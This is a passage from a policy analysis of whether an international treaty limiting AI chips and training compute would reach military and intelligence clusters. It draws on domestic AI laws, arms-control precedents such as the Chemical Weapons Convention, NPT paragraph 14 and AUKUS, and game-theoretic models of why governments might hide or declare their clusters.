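Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes China's approach as a set of rules for particular applications, such as generative AI and deepfakes. He thinks China is unlikely to adopt the general AI law that a group of scholars proposed in 2024. Military matters often have separate rules anyway. For example, China's Data Security Law of 2021 leaves the protection of military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army.

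### The American rule on large clusters

The nearest domestic precedent for a chip register is Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the rule covered machines in a single data centre, joined by links of more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

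The order did not specify the number format, so the threshold converts to H100s in two ways:

10^20 ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 101,000 H100s, using 16-bit numbers

10^20 ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 50,500 H100s, using 8-bit numbers

Even the lower figure is more than 3,000 times the 16-chip threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At its full rated speed, a cluster just below the American threshold could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days without its owner having to report it.

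The order did not mention government clusters. It placed the duty on companies, individuals and "other organizations or entities", which could arguably include federal agencies. But the order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. That law's definition of a "person" lists state and local governments but not federal agencies. The order also left military and intelligence uses of AI to a separate national security memorandum, which followed in October 2024.

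The most natural reading of the order is that the Pentagon did not have to report its own clusters, but a company running a large classified cloud region did. The order had no exemption for clusters that served military customers.

Whether the rule covered federal agencies made no practical difference to the nuclear weapons laboratories, because their largest machine, El Capitan, has a theoretical peak of about 8.7 × 10^19 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, just under the threshold. The national centres in the Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan would be large enough to reach it, so anyone reviving the rule would have to specify whether federal agencies must report.

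The reports would also have gone only to the American government. The draft by Scher and colleagues would send each country's register to its main rival, which is a much bigger concession for a military owner.

The Commerce Department proposed detailed regulations in September 2024, including quarterly reporting, but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Cluster reporting is not a priority in the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. Park lists the framework's six pillars as protecting children, safeguarding communities, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship, enabling innovation, and educating and training Americans.

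### The United Nations' non-military limit

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, which created an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments on AI governance, and limited both to the non-military domain. Two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024 had the same limit. The United States led the drafting of the first, on safe and trustworthy AI, and China led the drafting of the second, on helping poorer countries develop AI skills and infrastructure.

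In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea had proposed. The limit to non-military AI may therefore reflect a division of work between UN forums as much as a wish to shield armed forces from scrutiny.

It would still affect a chip treaty that grew out of the panel or the dialogue. Governments would have to agree to widen the scope of both before the panel could assess the risks from military clusters or they could negotiate about those risks in the dialogue.

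### Would treaty negotiators follow the same pattern?

Defence ministries are likely to ask for a similar exemption in a chip treaty. Many of the same governments would be negotiating, and their defence ministries would probably review every draft. They could also reuse the EU's phrase "regardless of the type of entity", which already covers contractors and cloud companies.

However, the similar exemptions in the EU, Korean and Council of Europe texts may largely reflect a single set of European decisions. According to Park, South Korea modelled its law on the EU's and made it less strict. EU countries make up 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members.

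The AI Act could not have put intelligence agencies under EU supervision, because the EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council of Europe's defence exclusion has even less to do with AI, because the organisation's Statute of 1949 excludes defence from all its work. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, makes the broader point that negotiating the convention in the Council of Europe affected its scope.

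But these legal limits explain only part of the EU's exemption. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain required phone and internet companies to pass customers' data to intelligence agencies, even though the purpose was national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a Verfassungsblog commentary, argues that the AI Act's exemption contradicts the EU's earlier case law. If so, lawmakers could have kept at least some private suppliers under the Act but chose to exempt them. Because the law did not force that choice, it would be better evidence about a future treaty than the exemption for the agencies themselves.

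The exemption covers national security but not public security, and the two are also hard to separate, according to the commentary. An operation against a terrorist group could count as either. Under a chip treaty, a government would have a strong incentive to call its own work national security and to dispute that label when a rival used it.

The biggest problem with using these laws to predict a treaty's exemptions is that the incentives differ. Making its own army answer to a domestic AI regulator doesn't protect a government from its rivals, so it gives up little by exempting the army. In a treaty, any exemption the United States won for its own clusters would normally cover China's as well. American officials who feared what the PLA might train would have to decide whether keeping their own clusters secret was worth leaving Chinese ones uninspected. Governments have accepted limits on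 their armed forces in exchange for limits on a rival's, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in START I.

Today's laws are a much better guide to a treaty on safety standards for commercial AI than to one meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The strongest evidence of what a treaty would leave out comes from the UN resolutions and the Council of Europe's national security clause. Governments negotiated both with each other, and no limit on the legal powers of the EU or an American state forced the exemptions. The United States took part in both negotiations, and China took part in those at the UN. But neither text let governments trade limits on their own military AI for limits on a rival's.

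The EU's decision to exempt private suppliers is moderately strong evidence that a treaty would leave out military clusters. South Korea's law is weaker evidence because its drafters followed the EU's model. The California, New York and Chinese laws are very weak evidence because they were never likely to cover military clusters. The American cluster rule is slight evidence against an exemption, since it did not exempt companies that served the military, but those companies would have reported to their own government.

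The laws are more useful for predicting what kind of exemption a defence ministry would request. The European and Korean exemptions depend on what the AI is used for, and none of the laws exempts AI simply because an army owns it. The European exemptions also cover private companies working for the state. A ministry that followed those examples would ask to exempt all the computing it uses for defence, including a classified cloud region that Amazon owns.

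## How have treaties treated military holdings of dual-use goods?

Treaties have covered military holdings of dual-use goods mainly when those holdings were the danger negotiators worried about and armed forces could give them up. When forces depended on the goods, negotiators usually left the goods out of the treaty or let states avoid inspection of them.

A dual-use good has both civilian and military uses. Aircraft, fuel, toxic chemicals and uranium all qualify, and each has its own treaty.

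| Treaty | Main provisions | Did the rule reach what armed forces held? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention (1944) | Article 3 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Articles 2(2) and 3(1) | Yes at home, but not for some operations abroad |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Articles I to V | Yes |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), weapon states | Article III | Only at sites they offer |
| The same treaty, other states | Article III; paragraph 14 of the model inspection agreement | Yes, until a state withdraws material for a permitted military use |

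### Aircraft and fuel

The Chicago Convention sets the basic rules for international civil aviation. Article 3(a) limits it to civil aircraft, and Article 3(b) excludes aircraft "used in military, customs and police services". The exclusion depends on how an aircraft is used, not who owns it, so an airliner that an air force charters to carry troops may fall outside the convention for that flight.

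Military aircraft do not need the airworthiness certificates that Article 31 of the Chicago Convention requires of airliners, but under Article 3(c) they may not fly over another country without its permission. Article 3(d) adds a weak safety duty by requiring governments to have "due regard" for civil aircraft when they write rules for their military aircraft.

The Kyoto Protocol exempted only some military emissions, although people often say it exempted the military altogether. Article 3(1) capped a country's total greenhouse gas emissions, including those from tanks and barracks at home. The exemptions mostly covered emissions abroad. Article 2(2) left fuel for international flights and shipping to two other UN bodies, and a decision that governments adopted alongside the protocol (2/CP.3) kept emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter out of national totals. The reporting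 guidelines also let governments merge figures to protect military information, so outsiders could not always see how much an army had emitted. American negotiators had pressed for the exclusions, although the United States never ratified the protocol.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention went much further. It gave each member 30 days to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that had made them (Article III), and required it to destroy both under inspection (Articles IV and V). Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the original ten-year deadline.

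Industry and armed forces both need toxic chemicals, so Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose instead of banning all toxic chemicals. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Article II(9)(c) permits military uses that do not rely on poisoning people. For example, an air force may keep hydrazine, a poisonous fuel that runs the emergency power unit in F-16 fighters.

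The convention also lets armed forces make small amounts of nerve agent to test gas masks and other protection. Part VI of its Verification Annex limits each country to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for all permitted purposes combined, and inspectors visit the facilities that make them.

The major powers could accept these terms partly because they no longer valued the weapons much. In 1985, years before the convention, the US Congress ordered most of the American stockpile destroyed.

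### Two kinds of state under the nuclear treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article III requires only the other members to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Safeguards are the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) system of records, measurements and inspections.

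All five nuclear-weapon states have nevertheless voluntarily offered to accept inspections, partly because countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden only their own nuclear industries. Article 1 of the American agreement has the same national security exclusion as the Additional Protocol described earlier, and it lets the United States add sites to its list or remove them. The preamble to the UK government's (2018) agreement with the IAEA notes the heavier duty of the states without nuclear weapons, which accepted safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

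Inspectors therefore learn almost nothing about the weapon states' military holdings from voluntary offers. A similar rule for AI chips would let the United States and China show inspectors their commercial data centres and keep the rest off the list.

### How paragraph 14 works

States without nuclear weapons have a narrower way out. The NPT bans them from making nuclear explosives but does not ban other military uses of nuclear energy, such as a reactor that drives a submarine. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model safeguards agreement of 1972, covers the move from inspected stocks to such a use. Rockwood (2017), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, sets out the steps:

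1. The state tells the IAEA about the activity and confirms that it has not promised, under another safeguards agreement, to use this material only for peaceful purposes.
2. It promises not to use the material for nuclear explosives while safeguards do not apply.
3. The state and the IAEA agree when or in what circumstances safeguards will stop. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, and of any exports.
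4. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but its agreement covers only matters such as timing, procedure and reporting, and may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". Inspectors would know how much uranium had gone to the navy but would have no right under this paragraph to see the reactor.

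The paragraph is still narrower than a general military exemption. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* stresses that withdrawal from safeguards is not automatic, and that a facility or material is not exempt just because it is military.

### Why negotiators wrote it

Italy and the Netherlands wanted the option because they were interested in nuclear-powered ships. Moltz (1998), in *Closing the NPT Loophole on Exports of Naval Propulsion Reactors*, describes the result as part of a bargain in which the treaty's drafters had to permit a range of nuclear activities to win over states without nuclear weapons.

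The IAEA's director general first proposed that the agency's Board of Governors, a group of member states, approve each arrangement, but the negotiating committee refused. As Mayhew (2023) explains in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*, some members argued that no country should be able to block a use the NPT allowed just because it disliked that use.

The Board's role was left unclear. In 1978 Australia asked whether the Board would consider uses of paragraph 14. The director general replied by letter that his staff must report any use of the paragraph to the Board, which would then take "the appropriate action". On Mayhew's looser reading, the director general may consult the Board but does not have to. Neither the paragraph nor the letter specifies what the Board could do if it objected.

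Canada came closest to using paragraph 14, in the late 1980s. It planned to send uranium to a nuclear-weapon state and get it back as fuel inside a submarine reactor. According to Rockwood, a central question was when safeguards should stop. One Canadian option was to withdraw the uranium from safeguards before it left Canada. The IAEA's staff wanted withdrawal as late as possible, after the finished fuel had arrived and been recorded in Canada's accounts. Canada also considered a direct transfer between the two militaries without using paragraph 14. It then dropped the submarine plan, so the question was never settled.

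Brazil's safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, treats nuclear propulsion as a peaceful activity, so Article 13 provides for "special procedures" instead of the non-application of safeguards. This difference in wording has limited effect, because the details still depend on an arrangement that Brazil and the IAEA have yet to complete.

### The AUKUS test

In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership, under which Australia would acquire conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Australia now plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones. This has led to the first serious attempt since Canada's to complete an arrangement. The arrangement would fall under Article 14 of Australia's safeguards agreement, which follows paragraph 14 of the model agreement.

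The fuel makes the case difficult because the British and American navies use weapon-grade uranium, and one submarine core probably contains hundreds of kilograms of it. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb, as roughly enough for one weapon. Critics argue that AUKUS would move large amounts of weapon-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a state without nuclear weapons, according to a summary of a panel discussion that the IAEA circulated in 2025.

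The partners' main technical answer to concerns about diversion is that Australia would receive complete submarines or welded power units, because it is hard to remove nuclear material from a sealed reactor without leaving evidence. According to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, the three governments' cooperation agreement, in force since January 2025, also allows nuclear material and equipment to go to Australia only once an Article 14 arrangement for the exemption exists.

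Australia has offered more access than paragraph 14 requires. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that Australia provided early design information for the planned facilities and allowed a visit to a naval base and environmental sampling. Australia and the IAEA were also discussing checks before the fuel came under the arrangement and access to relevant places while the arrangement applied. The partners promise in *Agenda item 11* (2026), from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, that the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or hidden other nuclear work.

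Nobody can judge that promise yet, because the talks are confidential and unfinished. InDepthNews' *IAEA safeguards the continuing challenge of nuclear submarines* criticises an IAEA report on the programme for covering mostly procedure and leaving out the critical technical questions.

The old argument about the Board has also returned. China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda. The partners reject this as political interference in a confidential negotiation, but deny that they want to bypass the Board. In the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), Britain repeated that the finished arrangement would go to the Board "for appropriate action", a phrase that is almost the same as the one used in 1978 and no clearer.

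Other states will probably cite whatever terms Australia obtains as a precedent. South Korea formally asked for talks on its own arrangement in September 2026 (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026). It plans to fuel its submarines with uranium enriched to below 20% (The Korea Herald, *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, 2026), which would need further enrichment before it could make a practical bomb. The AUKUS partners say verification should differ between programmes, and this difference in fuel is a fair reason. But if each state negotiates in private, others will find it hard to tell whether its terms differ for technical reasons or as a favour.

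In *IAEA Safeguards, the Naval "Loophole" and the AUKUS Proposal*, Carlson (2021) argued that fears of many states using the loophole were overstated, because nuclear submarines are too complex and expensive for most of them. He has been mostly right so far, as Australia, Brazil and South Korea are the only states without nuclear weapons now negotiating or seeking arrangements for nuclear submarines.

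### What separates the treaties

How treaties treated military holdings of dual-use goods depended mostly on whether the holdings were themselves the danger, whether rivals could check them, and whether armed forces could do without them.

| Military holding | Was it the danger? | Could rivals check it? | Could forces do without it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Not for a treaty on civil aviation | Partly | No | Left out |
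| Fuel for operations abroad | A small part of it | Poorly | No | Partly left out |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, with inspectors on site | Yes | Covered |
| Weapon states' nuclear arms | Yes | Not well in 1968 | They thought not | Left out |
| Other states' uranium | Yes, if it went into a bomb | Yes, until it entered a submarine | Bombs yes, but some wanted submarines | Covered, with a way out |

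Danger alone was not enough for treaties to make states give up a military holding. Nuclear arsenals were the most dangerous holdings in the table, and the NPT left them with the five states that already had them. Armed forces' willingness to give up a holding fits the results best, but this explanation is partly circular, because often the main evidence that forces could do without something is that they gave it up. The 1985 order to destroy American chemical weapons is better evidence because it came before the Chemical Weapons Convention.

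The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons for everyone, including armed forces, without any inspections. Governments agreed to it despite having no good way to verify compliance, because they considered the weapons dangerous and of little military use. Poor verification left the ban weak, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme.

When armed forces will not give up a weapon but rivals can count it, governments may agree to limit it instead of banning it, as they did for mobile missiles in START I.

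### How AI chips compare

Whether military chips are part of the danger a treaty is meant to address depends on the treaty's purpose. The Chicago Convention is the closer model for a treaty on commercial AI products, while the Chemical Weapons Convention is the closer model for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence.

Rivals could probably count the chips at a declared site, but they cannot yet reliably check what a classified cluster is computing. On this condition, chips currently fall somewhere between chemical and biological weapons.

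Armed forces will not give up their AI chips, but a treaty might not require them to. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned chemical weapons but let armed forces keep toxic chemicals for other uses. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues similarly distinguishes using AI from training it. A defense ministry could still run DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but could not train another model with that much compute.

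The Pentagon wants to train very large models itself. Chemical weapons were losing military value when governments banned them, but defence ministries expect AI to become more valuable. That makes the nuclear precedents more relevant, and suggests that the strongest states might keep their own programmes outside a treaty or accept limits that bind a rival equally. A government that came to see superintelligence as a threat to itself might decide differently, but none of the treaties compared here depended on governments feeling threatened by a technology that did not yet exist.

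### Where the comparison fails

Armed forces buy AI chips commercially, whereas states made their chemical weapons and weapon-grade uranium in special plants that inspectors could list and watch. An army's H100 comes from the same production line as a bank's, and the army may rent it rather than own it. The dispute over when Canada's uranium should leave safeguards would therefore be harder to settle for chips. Inspectors might never learn where the chips went if the exemption began at the factory, but they could at least count them first if it began after installation.

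A treaty can also restrict armed forces that buy from commercial suppliers by limiting what those suppliers produce. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, affected armed forces without sending inspectors to their bases. Article 2B ended the production of halons, gases that put out fires in tanks and aircraft, in developed countries from 1994, except for uses that governments agreed were essential. The US military had to rely on stored and recycled halon and look for substitutes. A limit on chip production could restrict military supply in the same way, but armed forces would keep the chips they already had.

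Owners tend to replace AI chips within several years, while uranium withdrawn today would still work in a bomb centuries from now. An exemption for existing military chips would therefore matter much less over time if new chips stayed under control. A treaty could also start with a small set of sites and expand with each new generation of hardware. Baker found that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

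However, because chips are replaced quickly, slow negotiations are dangerous. More than five years after the AUKUS announcement, Australia still has no arrangement. If the computing capacity added each quarter kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about a hundredfold in five years, and a limit that was generous when talks began could be trivially small by the end.

Paragraph 14 is a poor model for chips mainly because software can change what chips are used for, while the paragraph depends on physical barriers. To turn submarine fuel into a bomb, a state would have to open the reactor, remove the fuel and process it, and inspectors could later measure the fuel that was returned. Chips in a sealed cabinet can switch from analysing radar images to training a banned model without anyone opening it.

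Suppose a ministry withdrew 1,000 H100-equivalents from monitoring for a year under a rule modeled on paragraph 14. It would report the number and type of chips, promise not to break the training limit, and return every chip undamaged. At the rate used earlier, those chips could have completed about 30 banned runs, and the ministry could have copied the finished models elsewhere. Counting the returned chips would not reveal the runs or the copied models.

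Many states could afford to use a military exemption for AI chips. Few can afford a nuclear submarine, but almost any army can buy 1,000 chips, and most will have a plausible military reason to want them.

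## Would defence ministries and intelligence agencies declare their clusters?

Defence ministries would probably declare the large clusters that a rival could find anyway. They would be more tempted to leave smaller, secret ones off the register, and intelligence agencies would have the strongest reasons to do so. What was declared would depend heavily on whether political leaders overruled their officials. No government has yet faced this choice with AI chips, so the evidence comes from theory and from experience with other weapons.

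### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

Two rivals should often be able to save money by agreeing to end an arms race, but they rarely do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Letting inspectors go anywhere could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses an enemy could exploit. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

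In their model, one state might arm in secret and a rival watches it. A deal can deter secret arming only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt to arm in a given period.
- λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period, and k is what it costs.
- S is what the two sides together gain from the deal, compared with having none.
- W is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, and V is what it would get if the rival caught it and the deal collapsed.
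- δ makes future gains count for less than present ones.

The left side is the largest reward the state could lose by cheating, multiplied by the chance that the rival finds out. The right side is the temptation to cheat. Inspections raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive.

But inspections also improve the rival's prospects in a war. If inspections reveal too much, the rival may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Suppose a deal needed inspections that caught at least 60% of violations, but inspections that caught more than 50% exposed the inspected state to attack. No level of inspection would then satisfy both sides. Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible if inspections did not create this risk, however tempting it was to cheat.

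Their model is probably too optimistic for AI because they assume that the rival learns immediately when secret arming succeeds. That assumption is why λ appears on the left side. A ministry could train a banned AI model and keep it on a disk for months without anyone outside knowing, so the risk of punishment would depend more heavily on τ.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the theory well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspectors. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Inspections might have detected this, but Britain opposed them because they would have shown how few supplies its forces had.

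### Are AI chips too much like ordinary computers?

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They sorted 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and industry use them. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

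| | Specialised use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: few obstacles | Warships: states rely on spying or limited inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear fuel production: states accept close inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites: agreements nearly always fail |

An arms control agreement falls in the "dead zone" when verifying it would require inspections that reveal too much about a state's other military systems. In the 1980s, for example, American officials thought they could not verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons without inspecting spacecraft, and that those inspections would expose other American systems too much.

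In 2023, Vaynman and Volpe predicted that AI would fall into the dead zone and that attempts to control it would face "insurmountable challenges". Their argument concerns military AI systems, whose purpose may be visible only in their code. A register of chips would be easier to verify, because inspectors can count hardware without knowing what a model does. But the chips are in widespread use, so a register alone seems closest to the warship case. Inspectors would face the problem Vaynman and Volpe describe if they also had to check whether a classified cluster was training a model or running one.

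### One ministry's choice in numbers

Suppose a ministry has a secret cluster and must decide whether to declare it. All the numbers here are invented to show how the choice works and are not estimates of what any real ministry would do.

Let p be the chance that the rival finds the cluster if the ministry hides it, L the penalty if that happens, V the value of the secret lead if it does not, and E the cost of exposing the cluster to inspectors. Then:

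Hide: (1 − p) × V − p × L

Declare: −E

Hiding is the better choice whenever p is below (V + E) ÷ (V + L).

| Case | p | L | V | E | Hide | Declare | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 35% | 100 | 40 | 20 | −9 | −20 | Hide |
| Better detection | 60% | 100 | 40 | 20 | −44 | −20 | Declare |
| Heavier penalty | 35% | 200 | 40 | 20 | −44 | −20 | Declare |
| Less revealing inspections | 35% | 100 | 40 | 5 | −9 | −5 | Declare |
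| A decisive secret lead | 35% | 100 | 200 | 20 | 95 | −20 | Hide |
| More intrusive treaty | 50% | 100 | 40 | 40 | −30 | −40 | Hide |
| Exposure worse than the penalty | 100% | 100 | 40 | 120 | −100 | −120 | Hide |

In the starting case, the ministry hides the cluster unless the chance of detection is above 43%. In the "more intrusive treaty" case, inspectors are more likely to find a hidden cluster but also learn more at declared sites, so the ministry still prefers to hide. In the last case, it hides even though the rival is certain to find out, because it fears inspection more than punishment.

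A ministry would have many clusters and could decide separately whether to declare each one. The chance of detection would be high for an undeclared site with 100,000 chips and low for a room with 100, so the most likely result is a declaration that lists the large sites accurately but omits some small ones.

### Reasons to hide

Spying is the most obvious concern. Coe and Vaynman describe how the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq in the 1990s and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Daley suggests that monitoring an AI site could reveal how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work.

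A ministry may also want to hide weakness. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that some of its stocks were "dangerously low" and that this was acceptable only while other countries did not know. That motive looks less important in the United States today, because the Department of War publicly called its own clusters fragmented when it asked Congress for money.

Some officials would want to keep a hidden reserve of chips in case the agreement collapsed. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could finish one of the draft treaty's banned runs in 1.2 days. The officials might intend never to use the reserve first, but a rival that discovered it could not know that.

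A ministry that expects its rival to hide clusters will be reluctant to declare its own. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called military AI a "prisoner's dilemma" at a summit in February 2026, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Governments want responsible use but fear falling behind.

### Known sites become targets

The war between Iran and the United States has made the fear of attack much more concrete. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, which Amazon blamed on a nearby strike, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reported a claim by Iran's Fars news agency that the Bahrain site was deliberately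 targeted to learn what such centres did for the enemy's military.

On 11 March an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 29 technology sites it called legitimate targets, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Most were listed because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services across the region (Euronews 2026). The same day, a strike on a data centre in Tehran disrupted salary payments to Iranian forces.

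Iran then struck an Amazon facility in Bahrain on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Its missiles hit Amazon data centres there again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The Revolutionary Guards said they had "destroyed" the July target, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's public status page.

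Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported in September that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline and that the company could not recover data held only in one of its three Emirati zones.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* gives good reasons to think the Emirati strikes were deliberate. It also says Iran was highly unlikely to have known whether American or Israeli forces were using the data centres it hit. Iran was therefore willing to attack known data centres on little more than the possibility of military use.

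This is strong evidence that a known site can become a target, but weaker evidence that declaring a site to a treaty body would make it a target. Amazon's sites were well known without any treaty, and satellites can find most clusters of that size. A register would add more danger for small clusters that nobody had noticed. An attacker would also learn from it which sites were military. RUSI points out that a data centre the armed forces own or operate is a lawful target, whereas one doing only civilian work is protected.

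Consolidation would make the problem worse, because moving small clusters into large buildings would let one strike destroy more chips. An army could keep copies of its data elsewhere, but it would still lose the chips.

### Reasons to declare

Declaring clusters can make a rival less likely to attack. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. According to Vaynman and Volpe, they also recognised that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack. But West Germany's civilian nuclear plants revealed little about its armed forces, while an intelligence agency's computers might reveal a great deal.

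Obstructing inspections can lead other states to suspect hidden weapons that don't exist. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors' visits, mainly to presidential palaces and to the office that ran Saddam's personal security. Coe and Vaynman cite recordings in which he and his officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. A ministry that hid a harmless cluster could create the same suspicion.

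States that import chips might declare clusters to keep their supply. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of Nvidia chips to the Emirati firm G42 and the Saudi firm Humain, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". That suggests buyers will accept reporting in return for chips. But in July 2026 the department lifted the restrictions on the Emirates, apparently without obtaining new security commitments, according to Just Security. So a supplier can give up this leverage for other political reasons. The leverage would also be weak against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips, and only partly effective against China, which can buy from Huawei.

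The two leading powers' most important reason to declare their clusters is probably to learn what the other is doing. Daley thinks an exchange of warnings could appeal to both if neither expects a small lead to become permanent, and if the harm from being surprised would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A country that expected its lead to be decisive would have little reason to take part.

A ministry that hid one cluster would still receive most of these benefits, including the rival's declarations and new chips, as long as nobody caught it. Losing those benefits is part of the penalty L in the numerical example, so they encourage honesty only if detection is reasonably likely.

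### Ministries, agencies and leaders

So far "the ministry" has meant the whole government, but a defence ministry, an intelligence agency and a head of government would each judge the drawbacks differently.

The negotiations over the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles are the best evidence that leaders can overrule their armed forces. The Soviet military had long resisted inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, memoirs and Politburo records show that political leaders came to believe the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, so inspections might embarrass the generals without weakening the country. In the example above, a ministry that puts the harm from exposure at 20 would hide the cluster, but a leader who puts it at 5 would order the ministry to declare it.

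American officials also had doubts. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections. Agreement became possible only after negotiators designed narrower checks, such as the missile detector described earlier.

Intelligence agencies are likely to be the most reluctant to declare their clusters, which may hold information that could identify their sources. Yet they would also gain the most from a rival's register, because their analysts would study it. Leaders would probably rely on them to judge whether the rival's declaration was complete, so an agency that opposed the treaty would have a good deal of influence over whether the treaty succeeds.

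Even a leader who wanted to declare everything might leave some chips out. If a ministry has bought chips piecemeal for years, its officials may not know where they all are. A treaty would need a way to correct honest mistakes without treating each one as a violation.

### What states have declared before

States have declared some military holdings accurately and lied about others.

| Case | What the state declared | What emerged later |
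|---|---|---|
| American and Soviet long-range missiles (START I) | Numbers, and coordinates of silos and bases | No large hidden missile force |
| American and Russian chemical weapons | About 28,000 and 40,000 tonnes | Both countries destroyed these stocks under inspection, but Britain later accused Russia of secretly making Novichok nerve agents |
| Soviet biological weapons | No programme | A secret programme employing tens of thousands of people, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 |
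| Iraqi weapons after 1991 | Part of its programmes | Iraq had hidden most of its biological programme |
| Syrian chemical weapons, 2013 | About 1,300 tonnes | International inspectors found gaps in the declaration, and investigators blamed the Syrian air force for later chemical attacks |

The missile declarations were easy to check, because each side had already photographed the other's silos from space. Silos are also built to survive attack, whereas a single drone can put a data centre out of action, so giving a silo's coordinates is less risky. Both countries were ready to destroy most of their chemical weapons, so they lost little by listing them.

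Biological weapons were much easier to hide, because no inspectors came and the laboratories could pass for civilian ones. A Soviet scientist who defected in 1989 gave Western governments their first detailed account of the programme. In Iraq, the breakthrough came when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. In both cases outsiders learned the most from defectors, and partly by luck.

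Large AI clusters are hard to hide, as missile silos are, but small ones can be concealed more easily, like biological laboratories. The historical record probably makes states look more honest than they were, because it omits violations that nobody discovered.

A state that is telling the truth cannot always prove it. After hiding weapons for years, Iraq could not persuade the United States that it had stopped. A country that made a false first declaration of its chips might also be disbelieved when it later told the truth.

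### Would China cheat?

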